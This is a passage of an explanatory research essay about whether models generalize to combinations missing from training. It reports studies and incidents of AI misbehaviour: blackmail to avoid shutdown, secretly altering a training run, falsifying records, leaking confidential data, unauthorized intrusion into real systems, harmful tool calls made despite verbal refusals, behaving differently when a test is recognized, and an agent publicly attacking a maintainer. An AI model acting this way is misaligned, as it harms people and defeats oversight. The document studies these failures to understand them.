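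Real networks reuse the same internal features for many tasks, so training on mathematics can change unrelated behaviour. The documents may also never have had much influence on behaviour in situations so unlike those they describe. Either way, a preference from earlier training can fade even when no later example contradicts it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Pretraining can also link a harmless behaviour to a harmful one. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Training on the documents alone barely changed the models' behaviour. After fine-tuning on 1,000 answers that showed only the rubber-duck style, the models began urging users to let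 their friendships lapse.

Across three characters and two models, fine-tuning on one of a character's two habits brought out the other in 23% to 93% of answers. The same fine-tuning never did so without the documents. The effect also depended on the specific habit. Another character is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning a model to be interested in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics brought out the wish for conquest in only 10% of answers.

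A model can also combine links from separate documents. Hahm and colleagues added a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document connected whisky with rubber ducks. Searching training data for dangerous pairs of behaviours would miss a link like this. However, a thousand documents written for the purpose give a model much stronger exposure to a character than it gets to most characters on the web, and each percentage comes from only 100 answers to ten questions.

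The fine-tuning examples fit both "explain science like a rubber duck" and "behave like Ducky", and the documents made the second reading possible. More web data adds more such characters, so it can create unintended readings of narrow training as well as remove them.

Something similar may explain a well-known failure in which fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code leads it to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The code is evidence about the kind of author who would write it, and the model may adopt that author's other traits too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal representations that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model never trained on the insecure code produced misbehaviour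 rates of up to 45.4%.

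## Do AI agents meet situations that their training did not cover?

Developers often train a model to decline harmful requests in conversation, then give it tools that can send emails, edit files or move money. The model's training has covered declining requests and using tools, but it may not have covered declining harmful requests that the model could carry out with those tools. Developers choose this training data, so they can check whether it includes the combination. Anthropic has checked this for one family of its models and published the results.

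### What changes when a model can act

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. An agent chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result becomes part of the agent's next input, sometimes hundreds of times before a person looks. This changes the model's situation in four ways:

| What changes | Example | What is new about it |
|---|---|---|
| Real permissions | The model can make a payment as well as describe one | Mostly a new combination, since harmful requests and tool calls are both familiar |
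| Long histories | A task takes thousands of actions over a day or more | A value outside the usual range, if training tasks were shorter |
| Other agents | The model finds files that another AI system left behind | A new combination if the other agent acts like a person or a program, and a new part if it acts like neither |
| Consequences | The model accidentally disables the machine it needs | Familiar parts, in an order that its own actions produce |

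Toy experiments on unseen factor combinations are most relevant to the first and last rows. An unusually long history is more like Herd's six-tined fork, which is outside the training range on one dimension.

An agent's long run is almost certain to be new as a whole. That needn't matter if the right next action depends on only a few features of the history, such as what the task is, who gave permission and whether the systems are real. But an agent's mistakes also affect what it sees next. If it breaks something, it has to decide what to do about it, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photograph still gets the same next photograph.

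### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when given tools. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with matching versions for plain chat and for a model with tools. For the requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how often it made a forbidden tool call on the matching version, such as one that requested protected data or skipped a required authorization.

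| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate is less reassuring than it looks.

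The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the versions with tools also name the tool to use. The researchers also identified a direction in each model's internal representation that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusal. If the representation were perfectly additive, like the vectors in the toy grids, a harmful request would produce as strong a signal along this direction with tools as without. In four of the five models the signal was weaker with tools, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

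These are open models, and small or old by current standards. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models from around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the models were told to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool. The study's design implies about 4,500 runs with forbidden requests under those instructions, so the rate was roughly one in twenty. Some of these cases may be milder than they sound, because the researchers scored the final message, which comes after the tool calls. A model that looked up private records and then declined to share them would count. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports safety failures with tools in models that stayed compliant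 in text, and describes agents that found multi-step ways around safety limits.

### A gap in Claude 4's training

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional workplaces where an AI agent could protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something clearly wrong. In the best-known test, the agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, although Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

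Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause. They report that nearly all of the training intended to make the Claude 4 models harmless consisted of chat without tools. This suggests a grid with one nearly empty cell:

| | Doing useful work | Declining to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | In training | In training |
| Tools | In training | Almost absent |

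The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour spread from other training, or the safety training left a gap. They favour the third. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. The test reads like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, so the model continues it the way such stories often go.

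This complicates the argument from web-scale data. The web contains descriptions of AI systems facing shutdown, but many are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Someone searching for this combination would find plenty of examples and count the cell as covered, even though the examples teach the wrong behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source of the model's expectations, but they didn't trace the behaviour to particular documents.

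A test that changed the AI's name provides some evidence for their account. In a scenario where the agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though it still misbehaved often as Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is acceptable, but the safety training had taught good behaviour to a character called Claude. The model seems to have tied good behaviour partly to that character, much as a model can tie shape to colour when the two go together in training.

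The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, none written to address blackmail, and misbehaviour fell significantly. On its own, this is weaker evidence, because good examples might reduce misbehaviour whatever its original cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual safety training reduced misbehaviour only slightly in a smaller model, and that the improvement stopped early. Similarly, in the toy grids, adding examples from cells already in the training data did little to improve results on the missing cell.

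### Nearby examples and distant ones

The obvious remedy is to add training data for the missing combination. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. They compared this dataset with several others by the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

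| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chat advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising if the only problem was an empty cell, because 10,000 examples filled the cell and most of the misbehaviour remained. In the toy grids, the label "triangle" gives the model all the information it needs about a shape. But a response in which an AI just continues its work fits many rules, including "don't do this" and "don't notice the opportunity". Kutasov and colleagues say that the better responses were more likely to include ethical reasoning, whereas in the others the AI ignored the possibility of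 doing wrong. Such reasoning excludes some of the unintended rules, as a distinguishing level does in CoinRun.

The last row is the best evidence for broad generalization. In this dataset, a person asks for advice about a difficult choice, such as whether to get around an oversight rule for a good reason, and the model answers carefully in ordinary chat, with no tools and without its own future at stake. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as a set of closely matched dilemmas that was 28 times larger. The model trained on the advice also did better on a wider assessment of behaviour than models trained on either size of the matched set.

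The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer in the dataset, then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added data.

These results give both sides of the debate some support. Chat, tools and a vast pretraining set were not enough to make Claude 4 behave well in the tests, so a gap in training did lead to failures in a large model. But the developers closed nearly all of the measured gap in behavior with data from a different setting, a kind of generalization that small networks often fail to show.

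The results also suggest that the two-by-two grid is too simple. If the main thing missing from training had been tools, advice without tools should have helped less than it did. The advice differed from the tests in setting but was close to them in moral content, because the researchers generated it from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests. Perhaps the earlier chat data contained too few dilemmas of this kind, or too little explanation of what made an answer right. In that case, the advice filled one cell (this kind of dilemma in chat) and the model generalized to the neighbouring cell (this kind of dilemma with tools).

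A separate experiment added tools but no dilemmas. The researchers took existing chat exercises for reinforcement learning and added descriptions of tools that were no use for the task, leaving the user's request unchanged. They also made the background instructions more varied. Misbehaviour on the tests then fell faster during training, an improvement they call small but significant. Because they made both changes together, the tools may explain only part of the improvement. Since the tools were irrelevant to the exercises, adding them may have taught the model to behave the same way whether or not it has tools.

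In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents survived reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, however, later training largely outweighed the documents' effect in distant situations, possibly because that training, unlike Anthropic's, was not aimed at harmlessness.

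### A perfect score on a familiar test

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which received the broader remedies instead of the matched dilemmas. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, but its result agrees with the controlled comparison between the matched dilemmas and the advice.

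Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well partly because it recognized the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test. That is an improvement, but models pretrained after the test was published may have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models that could not have read about it, so their results are stronger evidence of generalization than the later perfect scores.

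### Told it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. This produced an unusual combination of cues:

| | Surroundings look simulated | Surroundings look real |
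|---|---|---|
| Instructions describe a simulation | Ordinary test | The incidents |
| Instructions don't mention one | Unconvincing test | Ordinary use |

Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 could recognize the individual cues. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Some difference is reasonable, because being told that something is a simulation is evidence that it is one, just as snow is evidence of a polar bear. The copies also had to say whether the evidence was real, while the model in the run could ignore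 that question and often did.

However, a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what the model did. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, with clearer signs that the target was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays either way. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks on real targets to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. The September assessment says that this account relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own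 beliefs.

The length of the runs, which involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, also mattered. Anthropic replayed the moments before Mythos 5 took harmful actions and inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A short test with the rules at the top could easily miss this drop.

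A different factor misled Claude Opus 4.7. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Training that only taught models to recognize when a target is real therefore wouldn't have fixed the problem.

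Anthropic found no single cause in its training data. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. This resembles the structural gaps in web data. Developers can't let a model practise on real victims, so even very realistic targets in training are usually harmless, and adding more simulations doesn't change that. But developers can reward the model for respecting limits whether or not the target is real.

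There is some evidence that training can improve behavior in situations it did not cover. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's reinforcement learning from a midway point, adding more exercises that teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. A grader then scored how far the model twisted evidence to suit its task in scenarios it hadn't trained on, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more of these exercises. Anthropic had dropped early versions of the exercises from the released model's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake.

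Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The older Opus 4.6 did so in 21%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a stage in steady improvement. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the system running the test tries to provoke harmful actions and a model may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation.

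A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This suggests that there have been few such incidents so far, but it is weak evidence about the error rate for this combination of cues, because hardly any of those transcripts would have included those cues together.

### How often do newly written scenarios expose a failure?

Lynch and colleagues set out to find new failures in models that were current in mid-2026. They wrote simulated workplaces, ran models in them and revised the scenarios. The table covers three of the results, each based on 20 runs per model with 12 or 13 models:

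| Scenario | Failure counted | Lowest and highest count in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent objects to a training run it has to carry out | Secretly altering the run | 0 and 11 |
| A company founder hides a payment to himself | Altering company records to conceal evidence | 0 and 20 |
| An AI company misreports a safety result | Sending confidential information outside without permission | 0 and 3 |

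These numbers don't measure how often agents fail in real work, because the researchers were looking for failures and adapted the scenarios to the models they were testing. Four striking scenarios could have been selected from ten attempts or from 400, which would imply very different failure rates across all the scenarios someone might write.

Readers can't use the counts to rank the models either. A low count may only mean that the researchers didn't find a version of the scenario in which that model fails. In the third scenario, Opus 4.5 made no disclosures in the final version but made some in earlier versions with a more active human colleague. Even without this problem, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

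The search does show that a model can do well on old scenarios and still fail often on new ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with a perfect score on the blackmail test, altered the company's records in 8 of 20 runs.

### Why deployment keeps producing new situations

Developers can train a model only on situations they know about or can imagine. When it does well, people trust it with longer tasks and more permissions, and connect it to other systems, including other agents. The model then meets combinations that hardly existed when its training data was collected. A more capable model can also get into new situations even if nobody changes its permissions. A weaker model in the cybersecurity tests might have failed to get outside the exercise, and so never had to decide what to do there.

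Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a new situation arose from ordinary parts. A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The web has long contained rejected contributions and angry posts about them. The new part was an agent that could submit the work, read the rejection and publish a reply without anyone approving each step.

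The strongest reply is that a model that has learned why coercion is wrong doesn't need an example of every such case. The advice experiment supports this, since a small amount of well-explained data improved behaviour in a setting the data didn't cover. But the researchers already had a test for the failure they wanted to fix, and could discard datasets that didn't work. They can't measure whether the explanation carried over to a situation no one has thought of until someone devises a test for it or an agent meets it in use.

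Developers can shorten that delay. Anthropic now includes misconfigured exercises in its pre-release tests and is adapting its evaluations to cover runs that last thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and groups of agents. It expects that other gaps remain.

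## Which experiments would settle the dispute?

The most direct experiment is to remove a combination of factors from realistic training data, retrain the model and test it on that combination. Audits of existing CLIP models can't isolate the effect of a combination's absence, because combinations missing from web data tend to be unusual in other ways too. Researchers have run the removal experiment with images and, on a smaller scale, with text.

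### Sketches of lions

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues designed the strongest version so far in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs and varied which drawings and other pictures they added, keeping the training sets similar in size. Each model then had to name sketches of the same 15 things, including a lion, a banana and a saxophone, choosing from 345 names. Every training set had photographs of all 15.

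| Sketches in training | Clip art, paintings and other styles in training | Accuracy on the 15 sketched classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19.5% |
| None | Yes | 30.1% |
| The other 330 classes on the list | No | 19.2% |
| The other 330 classes on the list | Yes | 28.1% |
| Only classes that are not on the list | Yes | 36.9% |
| All classes, including the 15 tested | Yes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points, even though the models had still not trained on the added sketches. Adding sketches of 330 other classes should have helped further, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%.

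The reason is probably a shortcut like the one in the opening grid, where a model could use colour to rule out a shape. None of the added sketches showed a lion or any other tested class, so a model could learn to rule out all 15 tested names whenever it recognized a sketch, and training would never penalize this. A model trained without those sketches has much less opportunity to learn the shortcut. To test this explanation, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

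The two-point fall is weak evidence by itself, because results varied by about a point between training runs and the same comparison showed no fall for clip art. The 8.8-point gain from replacing the sketches is much stronger evidence, and a similar gain appeared when training included no other styles. But the replacement may have made the shortcut harmless without removing it, because a model can't choose a name that isn't on the list. Developers usually can't restrict the possible answers in this way when people ask open-ended questions.

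The best mixture without the tested combinations closed about 70% of the gap in performance between training on photographs alone and training on everything. This supports the claim that models can handle new combinations, though imperfectly. They could barely do so for quick doodles. A model trained on varied styles correctly named 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from the 15 classes it had not. The researchers found that the network's middle layers processed doodles less like other pictures, so what it had learned about lions, for example, from other pictures did little to help it recognize a doodle of one.

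The experiment also shows how web data can hide such failures. When the researchers started from CC12M, a set of about 12 million web images with captions, accuracy on the tested sketches was 48.3% before they added any other styles. They attribute this to the many sketches and clip-art pictures in CC12M, which probably already included the tested combinations.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used larger datasets but removed all sketches, paintings and other renditions, leaving 57 million natural images. The model therefore lacked a whole value of the style factor as well as particular combinations, which makes the gap closer to what Herd calls a bay than a lake.

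They compared training sets of 57 million images on test pictures that they had cleaned to contain only the intended style:

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

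Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random web sample. The ratio was around 0.4 on most rendition tests and stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding photographs therefore didn't close the gap, although nobody has run this comparison with billions of images.

The researchers set their automatic filter so that 98% of the images it labelled natural were natural, which would leave about a million non-natural images in the dataset. Any renditions among them would make 17.8% an overestimate of what a model can do without training on renditions.

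Photographs still helped indirectly, because models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. As in CoinRun, a limited number of the right examples can be enough, and broad training data may reduce that number.

### Removing sentences

For text, the hard part is deciding how much training data to remove. English has a rare construction in which "a" comes before a plural, as in "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Misra and Mahowald found that language models could learn this construction from training data that contained no instances of it, helped by related constructions such as "a few days". So a model can pass a test on a withheld combination by learning from related text, even if the combination never leaked into its training data.

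Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, measured how much such related text matters. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 points of grammar. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each point of grammar, they did the following:

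1. They used hand-written rules to identify direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction.
2. They estimated how strongly each remaining sentence pushed the model towards the grammatical choice, and selected the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus.
3. They removed those sentences and retrained from the same starting weights.
4. They repeated the removal with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

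Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than removing the random ones. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the construction in question but only 0.3 points on the others. Where the researchers could make the comparison, removing 60,000 influential sentences that lacked the construction also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained it.

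These models have 67 million parameters, and the researchers removed the indirect evidence from the corpus but left the direct evidence in. The results still show what a larger study needs. A score that stays high after removal may reflect useful generalization from related text. If researchers keep removing text until the score falls, they may remove examples of the individual parts as well as of the combination. They need to decide in advance which text counts as an example of the combination, and to compare the drop in score with the effect of removing an equal amount of other text.

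*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) adds two useful controls. First, it trained small language models in two runs, with each of 27 ordered pairs of skills included in one run and held out of the other. Differences in difficulty between pairs therefore can't explain why the models did worse on held-out pairs. Second, it tested the models on new examples of the trained pairs. The models combined skills on the examples they had trained on, but not on held-out pairs, and mostly not on new examples of trained pairs either. Without the second control, the failure would have seemed specific to missing combinations.

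### Does a toy result predict a real one?

Removal experiments measure only the models that researchers retrain. Using a toy result to predict the behaviour of a much larger model assumes that the result also holds for that model. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested one version of this assumption in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* by asking whether different tests of compositional generalization rank the same models in the same order.

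They used four datasets in which a model turns a sentence into a formal command, a logical expression or a database query. Programs had generated two of the datasets and people had written the other two. The researchers divided these into training and test data in 18 ways, trained six kinds of model on each, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

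Six models form 15 pairs, so each average can be converted into an approximate number of pairs in the same order:

| Rankings compared | Average tau | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, with models trained again | 0.76 | 13 of 15 |
| Two tests written by people | 0.54 | 12 of 15 |
| Two computer-generated tests | 0.22 | 9 of 15 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 9 of 15 |
| Random order | 0 | 7 or 8 of 15 |

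Computer-generated tests were little better than chance at predicting which model would do best on a human-written test. They predicted results on other computer-generated tests hardly any better, so artificial data can't be the whole problem. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests met Sun and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 for strong agreement.

The study is now mostly of historical interest, since its strongest models, T5 and BART, are far smaller than current language models. It also concerns how models rank, whereas the toy grids in this dispute are used to predict the effect of a change in training data. More varied combinations could improve all six models even if their ranking differed on every test. The sketch experiment supports using toy grids to predict the effects of training data, because a shortcut that is easy to see in a three-by-three grid also appeared in CLIP.

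More recent work gives mixed evidence on whether gains on one test carry over to another. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The flat result is only weak evidence against carry-over, because the model scored near chance on the puzzles throughout. Fine-tuning on rewritten questions from one programming benchmark raised accuracy on another from 55% to 67%.

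The MuSR result shows that practice with a benchmark's format and typical solutions can add twenty points to a model's score, even when the particular questions are new. An experiment on withheld combinations therefore needs test questions that differ in form from anything in the matching training data. It also needs a second test of the same ability, on which the model scores well above chance.

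### Was the combination really missing?

Researchers can now quickly search some training sets with trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. Its indexes cover 5 trillion tokens, and counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

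The engine can also search for documents that contain several phrases, as a search for combinations requires. But *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the engine to count how often diagnoses occur with medical concepts, reports some practical limits. Two phrases count as occurring together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, so a search could miss the combination in a long article that names a disease at the start and a symptom at the end. A query can list at most four alternatives for a phrase, and differences in capitalization and spacing change the counts.

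*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds long passages of a model's answer in the model's training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one example, it found a line of arithmetic from the model's solution to a competition problem word for word in the post-training data. This match doesn't show that the model had seen the whole solution, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

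Exact searches miss reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often could no longer find the true source of longer pieces of code when only the variable names had changed. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) developed a search that tolerates replaced, added and missing words. Exact matching had flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions as present in a web corpus. Their method flagged 36 more, of which 29 were genuine matches. One was to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the corpus contained the same puzzle with 139 and 19. However, the method works word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

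Searching by meaning finds far more matches. Spiesberger and colleagues turned 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data into vectors that represent meaning. They looked for the nearest matches to each benchmark question and used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such match for 76% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces and for all of the basic Python exercises in MBPP. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

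These figures favour the claim that little is new to a web-trained model, at least for programming exercises. They also make it harder to prove that a combination is missing from the training data. The judge missed 30% of the CodeForces matches in which human reviewers found that the training example covered only part of the problem or a more general version of it.

A model's own output can't settle the question either. Ken Liu's *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed from the training data the texts a model could complete word for word, then retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them. When the researchers also removed everything that shared any run of five tokens with those texts, the figure fell to about 1%. The remaining examples in *Language Models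 May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) include a list that runs from "Part 1" to "Part 9" and a calendar of consecutive December dates, which a model can continue by following the pattern.

To estimate how many examples of a withheld combination a corpus search misses, researchers could write 100 paraphrases of the combination, add them to a copy of the corpus and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80 of them, along with 40 real examples, it has probably missed about 10 more real ones. This estimate works only if the paraphrases are as hard to find as the real examples.

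### Four tests

Four tests would together cover the three claims about toy experiments: that nothing is new to the model, that large models handle whatever is new, and that toy training is too different from web-scale training to compare.

An audit of real use would take a random sample of requests and agent tasks, list the factors that affect the right response, and search the training data for each combination by meaning. It should report two figures for the share of combinations that are missing, one weighted by how often each combination occurs and the other by how much harm an error would do. Only developers have both the usage records and the training data, but they could let outside researchers run the audit.

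A second study would pretrain language models with chosen combinations of factors withheld, and topic and language would be convenient factors. For example, researchers could remove all Finnish text about chess and replace it with more text about chess in other languages and more Finnish text on other topics, so that neither chess nor Finnish became rarer. One model would lack half of the chosen combinations and another would lack the other half, as in the experiment with pairs of skills. The researchers would test each model on the parts of each combination separately, on new examples of combinations it had seen, and on the missing combinations. They would repeat the study at several sizes.

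The third test would make the same change to the training data of small and large models. Researchers could train small models in which each skill appears with two, four, eight or sixteen partners, use the results to forecast the accuracy of a much larger model, and publish the forecast before training it. They would need to test at several points in training, because a small model that stops too early could fail for lack of training even if its data were sufficient. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters had to produce a word form whose combination of features was missing from the prompt. It could copy the stem and recover the role of each feature hundreds of billions of tokens before it could combine them. Its accuracy on a four-option version of the task rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens.

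The remaining test concerns behaviour, and would cross two settings, chat and tools, with two kinds of behaviour, doing useful work and declining harm. One version of a model would train on all four cells. Another would train on the same amount of data with no examples of declining harm when it has tools. Anthropic's training comparisons come close to this, but they changed the moral content and explanations in the data as well as the setting. The effect of the missing cell would be:

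effect = (harm with tools − harm in chat, cell missing) − (harm with tools − harm in chat, all cells present)

Suppose the fully trained version acts harmfully in 1% of chats and 3% of tasks with tools, and the other version in 1% of chats and 15% of tasks with tools. The effect is (15 − 1) − (3 − 1) = 12 percentage points. Subtracting the second bracket removes the increase in harmful actions that tools cause even when training covers them. The researchers should also ask the model whether each request is harmful, because failing to recognize harm is a different problem from recognizing it and acting anyway.

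The experiments would need to test the original model before any post-training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* did this before training the model with a family of arithmetic patterns withheld. The original model could write the patterns but very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Its later success is therefore unlikely to have come from an ability it already had.

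| Test | If nothing is new | If large models handle new combinations | If toy training is too different | What would count against a claim | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of real use | Nearly every request has a match in the training data | No prediction about the share of matches | No prediction | Many frequent or costly requests without a match, against "nothing is new" | The search misses paraphrases or counts poor matches |
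| Pretraining with combinations withheld | Removal may cause failures, but ordinary web data would prevent them | Little or no drop in large models | The drop bears no relation to the drop in toy models | A drop that persists as models grow, against "large models handle them" | Leftover examples, or removal of the parts along with the combination |
| Same change in small and large models | Adding combinations to ordinary web data changes little | Large models need few partners for each skill | Forecasts from small models fail | Accurate forecasts across several tasks, against "too different" | Small models have had too little training, or large ones already score near 100% |
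| Setting crossed with behaviour | Pretraining covers the empty cell, so good behaviour carries over | Good behaviour carries over, especially in large models | Small agents trained on the same grid fail in different ways | A large effect in capable models, against the idea that pretraining or size is enough | Exposure to similar situations in pretraining, or a model that recognizes the test |

### How many combinations to withhold

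Thousands of questions about a few combinations can give a precise answer about those combinations and a poor one about combinations in general. For the pretraining study, the important number is how many combinations the researchers withhold. They would compare accuracy on each one between the model that saw it and the model that didn't:

number of combinations = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / smallest average drop worth detecting)²

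The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The other numbers here are assumptions that a pilot study could replace:

1. The researchers want to detect an average drop of 5 percentage points.
2. They ask 20 questions about each combination, and accuracy is about 88%. Chance alone then gives the differences a standard deviation of about 10 points.
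3. The true effect varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 17 points. Together, the two sources give √(10² + 17²), or about 20 points.
4. The study needs (2.8 × 20 / 5)², or about 125 combinations.

Even with unlimited questions about each combination, the experiment would need about 90 combinations. With only 15, it could reliably detect an average drop of about 14 points or more. If sketches vary this much, the 15 classes in the CLIP experiment are enough to establish the 25-point gap between training on photographs alone and full training, but not to show that a two-point drop would hold for other classes.

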